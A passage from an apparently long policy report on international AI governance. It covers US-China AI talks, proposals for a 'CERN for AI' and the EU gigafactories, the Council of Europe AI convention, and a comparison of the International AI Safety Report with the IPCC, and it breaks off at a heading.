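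As sceptics say, the talks have not slowed the race. Their stronger claim, that the talks take the place of something better, is harder to support in this case, because the Trump administration was rejecting binding limits before the dialogue began and China did not offer to open its laboratories to inspectors. Without the talks, the two sides would probably still have had no limits and would also have lacked a channel for communication.

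How much verification matters also depends on the promise. The Incidents at Sea agreement had no inspectors, but a captain could see whether a Soviet ship was pointing its guns at him, and his own navy could retaliate. Exchanging methods for testing models would also need little trust, because each side could run the other's tests on its own models and see whether they worked. The promise to keep humans involved in major military actions is harder to verify, because no outsider can tell from a missile strike whether a person chose the target, approved a machine's choice after a few seconds or took no part at all. Each government would need access to the other's command systems to check, and neither is likely to grant it.

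Contact has not steadily built trust between the American and Chinese armed forces. They have held regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, with some interruptions, and in 2014 they agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The rules gave both sides a common standard for judging those encounters, but the Chinese pilots had orders, or at least permission, to fly dangerously.

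An AI channel could avoid repeating part of this history if the two governments gave it routine traffic, as the Risk Reduction Centers had, so that duty officers could answer it without a political decision. The governments could start by exchanging test messages, as the hotline's operators did every hour, before they agree on what counts as an incident.

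## 2023 to 2026: the CERN for AI that was not built

A channel for reporting AI incidents costs two governments very little, but a CERN for AI would cost billions a year. The politicians who praised the idea after 2023 put most of their money elsewhere. Disagreement among its supporters was part of the trouble. Some wanted a safety laboratory, and others wanted computing power for universities, a European rival to OpenAI, or a single international project to replace the competing companies.

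### Four proposals with one name

Gary Marcus first suggested a CERN for AI in 2017, and by 2023 he wanted it to work on safety. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce, argued that an international institution could do safety research in a controlled setting and without a profit motive, according to a Chatham House study. The study lists what the laboratory would need, including its own data centres and privileged access to companies' models and training data. It could then produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as common robustness tests for models and tools for auditors. But the laboratory would probably not build the most capable models, so it would know only what companies told it about them. Safety researchers who joined it would also move further from where the riskiest work happens.

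University researchers complain that they cannot afford the computers they need. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that a centre shared by a few elite universities, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, would need at least a hundred times as much money. That implies $1 billion to $10 billion or more, and he cites CERN's Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope as proof that scientists can organise projects of that size.

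The European version is the most expensive. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, roughly eight times what CERN's members pay in dues over the same period. Europe would use the money to build its own frontier models and support start-ups around them. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the think tank (then the International Centre for Future Generations) complained that earlier proposals had "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia".

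The most ambitious version of a CERN for AI would replace the race between companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. He compared AI development to a world in which one person constructs each building alone because the law forbids builders to work together. The Future of Life Institute (2024) wanted one facility to do all frontier training runs, supervised by an agency like the IAEA. Belfield preferred a partnership of companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

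Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long favoured something similar. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and said he had always hoped that developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached human-level AI, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a variant in which "bridge powers", countries that host none of the leading developers, form a partnership. It cites Airbus, a commercial manufacturer, as a precedent alongside CERN.

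A government could reasonably support one of these proposals and oppose another. A European competitor would join the race that Brundage's project is meant to end, and a safety laboratory that depends on companies for access could hardly compete with them for customers.

### What made CERN work, and whether AI allows it

Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, examines CERN's design in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and concludes that a copy for AI is unlikely to work. The features of CERN that matter most here are its treaty, its dues, its open results and the low commercial and military value of its research.

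CERN's treaty bound twelve European states that were close neighbours and mostly shared aims. Frazier writes that several of them closed national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN. Governments now want to keep AI research at home. South Korea aims to be one of the top three AI powers, and France has funded national "champions". Time is also a problem, because CERN's founders needed five years to get from the first proposal to a treaty in force, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

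The physicists also had no rich competitor. In the 1980s the United States tried to build a larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, on its own, and Congress cancelled it in 1993. The House had first voted to end its funding a year earlier, when CERN was planning a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost. Frazier takes this as evidence that even the largest economy struggles to do big science alone. The evidence is weaker for AI, because no company wanted to pay for a collider and several companies are paying for AI.

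CERN's dues, which are based on national income, would be easy to copy in principle. Some states pay them from their foreign policy budgets, which politicians are less inclined to cut. CERN does not promise that a state will get its share back in contracts. At CERN's 2026 rates, a European AI laboratory costing €10 billion a year would charge Germany about €2 billion and Estonia about €16 million, and each would have one vote. Germany accepts those terms for physics, where the sums are an eighth as large and nobody expects the results to decide which country's companies survive.

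Openness is harder to carry over to AI. CERN must publish its results, and in 1993 it gave away the software of the World Wide Web. Publishing the mass of the Higgs boson is harmless, but anyone who downloads a powerful AI model can remove its safeguards, and its developers cannot recall it. Even the Centre for Future Generations, which supports a CERN for AI, asks for "stringent security practices and tiered access protocols" in its advice on a European research programme. Chatham House adds that a laboratory might need to copy companies' models to test them properly, which would create another place from which they could be stolen.

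CERN's founders gave up little by ruling out military work because particle collisions had few military or commercial uses. A general-purpose model that writes good software can also look for weaknesses in other people's software. Allies already find such work hard to share. Frazier cites a study of cooperation between the United States and Japan, which found that American law barred Japanese nationals from sensitive government-funded research and that freer exchange of secrets would require changes to Japanese law.

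A shared AI laboratory would be easier to build than a particle collider in one respect. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent about a decade designing and building the Large Hadron Collider, whereas a data centre consists of many identical parts that builders can add in stages, as Chatham House points out. But a collider can lead its field for decades, while AI chips are out of date in a few years, so members would have to pay to re-equip the laboratory every few years.

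Chatham House also praises CERN's Council, where each state has one vote and sends one delegate from government and one from science. It argues that this structure guards against capture by companies and against the conduct of any one state, and cites the Council's suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022 as an example. The war in Ukraine still affected CERN despite the laboratory's ban on military work.

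### What Europe paid for

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Commission applied the comparison to a quite different project. It announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models, and called the partnership with industry "akin to a CERN for AI".

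By then it was already funding "AI factories", public supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. The first seven, chosen in December 2024, had about €1.5 billion in European and national funding. There were 19 by October 2025.

The gigafactories have moved more slowly. The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together they would hold at least 600,000 chips. The headline cost is €30 billion, which Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, splits into about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Open Future notes that member states are expected to match it, and that any further EU money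 depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

Eighteen member states joined the scheme, and bids were due on 12 November (Kalus, *EU Launches Call for Tenders to Establish Up to Seven AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The organisers have since moved the deadline to 3 December for one part of the call and 4 February 2027 for the other, because some governments had not finished budgeting for their share (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

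The research council that von der Leyen had promised became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, and was still compared to CERN. The Commission launched it in Copenhagen in November 2025 as a "virtual" institute, with €107 million for a pilot phase, less than a tenth of what CERN's members pay it in a year. RAISE funds networks of scientists and their access to computers, so it is closer to the pooled computing that Baldi wants than to a laboratory with its own site.

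The think tank that had urged von der Leyen on did not want a copy of CERN either. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) warn that the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste". Their blueprint borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, whose programme managers can start and stop projects quickly with little committee approval.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission to set up a joint research laboratory using public computers and private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The initiative starts with more than €1 billion and expects to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research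 lab*. The laboratory will be open and non-profit, will study new kinds of model, such as those that learn how the physical world behaves, and would have 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026).

That much time equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, around a seventh of the number planned for the smallest gigafactory. A single training run at the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order would use about 70 million of those hours on 2023 chips. EFAI could therefore test new ideas at a serious scale, but it could not keep pace with the American companies by doing what they do, so its founders' interest in new kinds of model makes sense.

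| | CERN | Gigafactories | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Twelve states, by treaty | The EU and participating states, by EU law and contracts | Seven states and the Commission |
| Money | Members' dues, by national income | About one-third public, two-thirds private | Public computing time and private investment |
| Equipment | CERN owns and runs it | Consortia build and run it, and public bodies buy time on it | Public supercomputers |
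| Purpose | Pure research, with results published | Computing for companies, researchers and public authorities | Open research on new kinds of model |
| Opening | 1954 | Planned for mid-2028 | Planned for spring 2027 |

EFAI is the closest of these to CERN, because governments founded it together to do open research. The gigafactories are closer to a bulk purchase. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, will pay for time at sites that others build and operate (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). EuroHPC's voting rules also differ from CERN's. The Commission holds half the votes on the board, and the states' votes on buying machines depend on what they contribute.

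In late 2026, no gigafactory had a winning bidder, and the machines Europeans could use were EuroHPC's supercomputers. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 AI chips and was among the ten most powerful machines in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of that class is due in 2027.

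### The Manhattan Project as a rival model

More often than CERN, Americans who wanted the government to act on AI cited the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI within about four years. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI, with long-term contracts for the leading AI companies and priority for them in defence supply.

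A national project of this kind would keep its results secret and aim for a military lead, the opposite of what CERN did. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that it would also be dangerous, because rivals would see it as an open bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage the data centres before it succeeded.

The US government invoked the Manhattan Project more readily than it copied its methods. In January 2025 Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. His November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and directed the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The platform may help scientists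 a great deal, but companies still build the frontier models.

Money is the main reason governments did not build a CERN for AI. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or about $30 billion today, and no company would have paid for it. In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $350 billion on capital investment. A government can also influence AI without building a laboratory. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

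Allies in a partnership like Belfield's could also lose access to what they help build. British and Canadian scientists worked on the atomic bomb, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut their governments off from the results. CERN's members had a treaty and a vote to protect them from being cut off in this way.

### Whether a laboratory distracts from limits

Campaigners for binding limits on AI tend to distrust the idea. In their view, governments already know enough to forbid the worst uses and lack only the will and the means to enforce a ban. A safety laboratory without powers would leave companies' incentives unchanged, and a European competitor would add to the race. Only the single project would end the race, so companies are least likely to accept that version. Chatham House warns, more mildly, that technical fixes could prove a "distraction" from regulation and public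 accountability.

Frazier takes the other side because he thinks governments have rushed to regulate what they do not understand. His example is car safety. For decades American regulators learned about dangerous cars from accident reports that often left out the cause. Then insurers paid for a research institute, engineers developed crash tests, and regulators used the results to write better rules. He would like AI research to come before regulation, though he thinks an IPCC for AI is a more realistic way to organise that research than a CERN.

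His example is a better argument for research than for delay. Rules based on poor evidence came before the crash tests and left drivers better off than they would have been without them. The case for a new safety laboratory has also weakened since 2023, because the national AI safety institutes now do much of the testing Marcus and Hogarth wanted, though not jointly with China.

The strongest historical support for joint research comes from a much smaller project than CERN. In 1976, when there was no prospect of a complete ban on nuclear tests, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts from East and West to work out how to detect underground explosions. Over the next two decades the group designed a worldwide network of seismic stations and ran trials in which countries exchanged their data. When governments negotiated a ban in the 1990s, they built its monitoring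 system largely on that work. An equivalent for AI would study how to confirm what a data centre is training, which any enforceable limit would require. It would need some chips and a few dozen specialists, and the countries involved would not have to share any models.

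## The Council of Europe AI convention and earlier human rights treaties

An enforceable limit on AI would need a legal basis as well as a way to check data centres. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the only treaty with binding rules on AI among the arrangements that governments set up between 2023 and 2025. The Council, based in Strasbourg, is separate from the European Union and has 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. The convention deals mainly with harms such as biased decisions and unlawful surveillance, and hardly at all with the catastrophic risks that governments discussed at Bletchley.

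### From a study group to a treaty, 2019 to 2024

Work on the convention began in September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, asked a new expert committee whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. All 47 member states at the time, including Russia, joined the expert committee's online meeting in July 2020, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Israel and the Vatican sent observers, according to Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020).

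The committee set out its options that December in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020). A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) would have been the strongest statement, but the committee thought it a poor place for detailed requirements. A protocol would also have sent AI cases to the European Court of Human Rights, which was "already overburdened" and might lack the technical knowledge to decide them. Governments could also have updated Convention 108 on data protection or the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and used the networks of officials that already worked with those treaties. But each treaty covers one subject, and governments had only finished revising Convention 108 in 2018.

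The remaining option was a new treaty. An ordinary convention would contain concrete rights and obligations, whereas under a framework convention people would have these only once their own country's laws provided them. The committee feared that states would refuse to join a detailed convention, or that rigid rules would hold back useful research. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights group, preferred an ordinary convention because the Council had a strong record of treaties that harmonise national laws and improve supervision.

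After the Council of Europe's first AI committee finished its work in December 2021, ministers told its successor to write a framework convention "conducive to innovation". According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states and the European Union joined the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Russia did not take part because the Council had expelled it in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine.

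The negotiators took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised text of November 2023 and also considered the G7's Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December still needed a third reading, and governments had reserved their position on every provision. The negotiators finished in March 2024. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Eunews (2024) reported that the first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

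### What governments have to do

The Council of Europe (2024) convention requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures to carry out their duties. A government whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones, and non-binding guidance can count as a measure. Measures should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe.

Articles 4 and 5 of the convention require states to make sure that the use of AI respects their existing human rights obligations and does not undermine courts, elections or the separation of powers. The convention creates no new human rights. As part of the rule of law, these articles also cover legality, the principle that officials may act only within their legal powers. Articles 6 to 13 add general principles, including dignity, equality, privacy and reliability. Article 8, on transparency, covers the labelling of AI-generated content, but the negotiators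 accepted that governments would have to balance openness against trade secrets and national security.

The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to combine government records and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it under the ECHR, partly because people could not find out how it worked. Article 14 of the AI convention requires states to ensure that such systems are documented, that the people affected can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. These duties apply only where a system can significantly affect human rights, and each state decides what counts as significant.

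Article 15 requires procedural safeguards, which could include human review. It also requires governments to seek to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, and to require testing before first use where appropriate. The negotiating committee has since adopted HUDERIA, an optional method for these assessments. Each state must also consider whether any uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that they need a ban, but it may conclude that none are.

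Each state that joins must also have independent oversight bodies with enough power, expertise and money (Article 26). Existing regulators can do this work. These states will meet as the Conference of the Parties, where they can recommend interpretations, discuss problems and help settle disputes. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding.

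The committee's proposals in the Council of Europe's 2020 study were more ambitious than the treaty. It proposed a right to refuse to deal with an AI system that could harm a person's dignity, and suggested a joint certification body like the Council's directorate for the quality of medicines, but the treaty includes neither.

### What the negotiators took from older treaties

The AI convention is linked more directly to its precedents than any other AI institution, because the Council of Europe produced both the convention and the earlier treaties. The preamble names the ECHR and Convention 108. It does not name the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine or the Budapest Convention, although the 2020 study presented both as models.

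The ECHR, signed in 1950, is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Anyone can complain to the court after trying the national courts, and its judgments bind the state concerned. The negotiators of the AI convention took the idea of an effective remedy from the ECHR and from UN and inter-American human rights treaties, but they did not include a court. Worry about the European court's caseload helps explain this. The United States, which has never accepted the jurisdiction of the equivalent court in the Americas, would also have been very unlikely to sign a convention that included one.

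Europeans can take complaints about AI to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg under the ECHR, but Americans, Canadians and Japanese have no comparable court. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had apparently used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who protested alone on the Moscow metro. The court held that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It could hear the case because the events took place before Russia ceased to be a party to the ECHR.

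Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, was the first binding international treaty on data protection. It gives people the right to find out what data an organisation holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. Article 14 of the AI convention extends that idea from data to decisions. Convention 108 also allowed ministers to invite countries outside Europe to join, and by 2020 it had 55 parties, including Uruguay and Senegal. The AI convention has the same provision but, unlike Convention 108, does not automatically cover companies.

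The Oviedo Convention of 1997 sets principles for medicine and biological research, such as consent to treatment. Governments added the details in later protocols, the first of which banned human cloning. The preamble to the AI convention similarly notes that it "may be supplemented by further instruments". Unlike the AI convention, Oviedo also contains outright bans, for example on creating human embryos for research, and lets governments ask the Strasbourg court for advisory opinions on its meaning. Oviedo also shows that opening a treaty to states outside the Council does not guarantee that they will join. Five such states, including the United States and Japan, helped to write it, but none of them joined. Britain and Germany never signed it either.

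The Budapest Convention of 2001 drew in non-European states, which Oviedo had not. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped draft it, and all but South Africa later ratified it. Like Budapest, the AI convention let non-member states negotiate and sign from the first day. It also copies Budapest's federal clause, which allows a central government to ratify without taking on duties that belong to its states or provinces. The Council of Europe's explanatory report cites the Budapest clause as a precedent. Both treaties have the parties consult periodically and exchange information on "significant legal, policy or technological developments". The shared wording is good evidence of copying, although other Council treaties have used the same phrases since 2001, so the AI negotiators may have taken them from the Council's standard wording. The AI convention omits the features that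 make Budapest useful to police, a list of specific crimes and a network of contact points that answer requests at any hour.

The word "framework" in the AI convention's title has a precedent in the Council's 1995 convention on national minorities. Under that treaty, a committee of independent experts examines each country's reports, visits the country and writes an opinion. The AI convention also requires countries to report, but it has no standing committee of experts, so governments will assess one another.

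### Private companies and national security

The negotiators disagreed over whether the treaty should bind companies and whether it should cover national security. The earlier human rights treaties had already dealt with both questions.

| Treaty | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR, 1950 | States must protect people against abuses by companies | States may limit some rights if the law allows it and a democratic society needs it; the court reviews this |
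| Convention 108, 1981 | Same rules as for public bodies | Exceptions under similar conditions |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Same rules for public and private medicine | Not among the general grounds for limiting rights |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | States must be able to hold companies liable for crimes committed for their benefit | Lawful government activity falls outside the offences |
| AI convention, 2024 | Each state chooses how to address the risks | States need not apply the treaty |

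The American delegation wanted the convention's duties to apply to public bodies and each state to decide whether to extend them to companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies included, as they would be under the EU's AI Act. Campaigners such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted the convention to cover companies fully. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, had asked in 2020 for a treaty addressed to everyone involved in AI.

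Article 3 contains the compromise on private companies. The full treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report allows these measures to be voluntary. In 2020 the expert committee had warned that voluntary approaches "lack effective mechanisms of enforcement, responsibility and accountability" and were not enough on their own. The negotiators conceded this point to keep the United States involved.

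By October 2026, three parties had declared how they would cover companies, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, and Norway will apply them too. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. The United States and Britain have not said what they will do, and need not do so until they ratify.

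The compromise is weaker than the ECHR's approach. In 2017, the Strasbourg court found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose private employer had read his messages. The court decided for itself whether the protection was adequate, so Romania could not defend itself by saying it preferred voluntary measures.

The EU and the United States had less to argue about on national security. The AI Act already excludes systems used only for national security, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to its member states. Article 3 of the convention lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out. The exemption does not cover ordinary policing, or the civilian uses of a system that also serves national security. The convention excludes national defence altogether. The negotiators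 took that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, so military AI was never really open for discussion.

Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports critics' complaints that the treaty created loopholes and lacked enforcement. The treaty's security exemption matters less in Europe than it appears to, because states there must still obey other human rights law. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards. But the exemption removes the duties to document a system, assess its risks and give people the information they need to complain. Those duties would be most useful against intelligence services, because people rarely know when these services are watching them.

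### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty had 21 signatures on its second anniversary, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU deposited its ratification in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

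Five ratifications will bring the treaty into force, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, signed for its 27 member states. They all belong to the Council, but none has signed individually. Unless that changes, the three will have to come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed (all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey).

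The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month that begins after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more states ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027, about two years and seven months after it opened for signature. The Budapest Convention, which also needed five ratifications, took almost exactly as long, and Convention 108 took more than four and a half years. The delay so far is therefore ordinary, but the treaty still lacks four of the five ratifications it needs.

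The United States signed the AI convention on the first day, under President Biden. Ratification would normally need two-thirds of the Senate, as it did for the Budapest Convention in 2006, and President Trump opposes international control of AI. His January 2026 order to leave the IPCC also listed the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. As of October, the United States had not withdrawn its signature from the AI convention.

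### What the binding force amounts to

The Council of Europe could produce a treaty because it routinely writes them. The AI convention is number 225 in its series. The Council had permanent legal staff and standard closing clauses to work from, while the G7 and the hosts of the AI summits had to improvise. The participants were also on fairly friendly terms and did not include China or, after 2022, Russia. The treaty required little of them, since they agreed to apply human rights obligations they already had, exempted their armed forces and could choose how to deal with companies.

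Once the convention is in force, a state that ratifies it and does nothing to implement it will be breaking international law, unlike a government that ignores the Bletchley Declaration. The difference is smaller in practice, because states must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means and a party can leave on three months' notice. If the EU weakened the AI Act, other parties could question it in the convention's conference of the parties but could not make it restore the rules.

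Ratifying the AI convention also brings few benefits. It provides for cooperation and the exchange of information, but offers no trade advantage or practical service like those of some earlier treaties. Parties to Convention 108 generally may not block the flow of personal data to one another on privacy grounds. Britain passed its first Data Protection Act in 1984 largely so that it could ratify that convention and protect its computer services industry from foreign restrictions. Police in countries that join the Budapest Convention can get electronic evidence from one another.

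Switzerland provides some evidence that the treaty can still change the law. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify. Because the country has no equivalent of the AI Act, it has to amend Swiss law, particularly on transparency, data protection, discrimination and supervision. It planned to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026.

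## The International AI Safety Report compared with the IPCC

States that join the Council of Europe's convention should take stricter measures where AI is more likely to cause harm, so they need some agreed account of the risks. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to provide one. Its British sponsors named the IPCC as their model from the start and adopted several of its working rules, but not line-by-line approval, which gives the IPCC much of its authority with governments.

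### What governments commissioned at Bletchley

In his speech of 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that governments should "take inspiration from" the IPCC, which was founded to reach an international scientific consensus. He proposed that the countries and organisations attending the summit nominate a global panel of experts to publish a "State of AI Science" report. France and Canada had announced a similar panel in 2018, but it became a body that ran applied projects.

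Sunak's panel would have published the report itself, but the plan changed within a week. Under the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report with a team of academics, and the countries' nominees became his advisers. The team would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and identify the questions that most needed study, but it would do no research of its own and recommend no policies. Britain would supply the secretariat and wanted the report finished before the next summit, about six months away.

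The British government published the rules for the report in February 2024. Its *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* describes them as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". Some of the wording is close to the IPCC's. The rules, in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), tell the writers to consider "relevant scientific, technical, and socio-economic evidence" and to stay neutral on policy.

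The same rules give the chair far more power than any IPCC official. Bengio chooses the writers and decides the report's scope and final wording. He has to seek agreement among the advisers, but if they cannot agree, he makes the decision. Advisers who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

### The editions so far

The team finished its interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues), in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The report credits 75 experts and covers what general-purpose models can do, how well developers can test them and make them safer, and what harm they might cause. Ireland's adviser used the right to dissent to object that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment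 study by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024).

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It lists 96 experts, including the writers, the senior advisers and the advisory panel, whose members came from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel included scientists, such as China's nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. Staff from Britain's AI Safety Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, ran the secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu and about thirty other companies and civil society groups commented on drafts.

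The writers stopped work on the report on 5 December 2024. In the eight weeks before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to remember that AI had improved since his colleagues assessed its risks.

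In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. According to the foreword to the first Key Update, the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. A month later, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had included. Bengio explained that careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he now co-chairs. The report also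 draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition but is not among the 29 countries listed in the second. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The team still published it on schedule.

Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The second edition found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December 2026, the best agents often finished jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

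### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The IPCC's procedure takes much longer than that of the International AI Safety Report, as its sixth and latest complete assessment shows. Governments and observer organisations nominated experts, who drafted chapter outlines at a meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017. Governments approved the outlines that September, before anyone began writing the chapters.

Governments and organisations then nominated 2,858 people as authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by member governments, chose 721 of them from 90 countries. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the Bureau looks for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The authors worked in three groups, covering the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to reduce emissions.

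Outside experts commented on each group's first draft, and experts and governments commented on the second. Governments then commented on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. Authors had to answer every comment in writing, and review editors checked that they had dealt with the objections. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies, so anyone can see who asked for a change and why the authors accepted or refused it.

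| Volume of the sixth assessment | Finished | Authors | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | August 2021 | 234 | More than 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Effects and adaptation | February 2022 | 270 | More than 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Reducing emissions | April 2022 | 278 | More than 18,000 | 59,212 |

That comes to almost 200,000 comments, or about 255 for each author.

IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a fixed five-level scale, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent.

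Finally, governments meet to approve the summary line by line. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, and any delegation can object. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can reject a change that contradicts what the chapters say. Governments accept the chapters as a whole. The 2022 meeting to approve the summary on reducing emissions ran more than two days over. The IPCC finished the last part of the assessment, a synthesis of the three volumes, in March 2023, five and a half years after governments had approved the outlines. Pouget and colleagues say a cycle usually takes five to seven years.

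### One claim in each process

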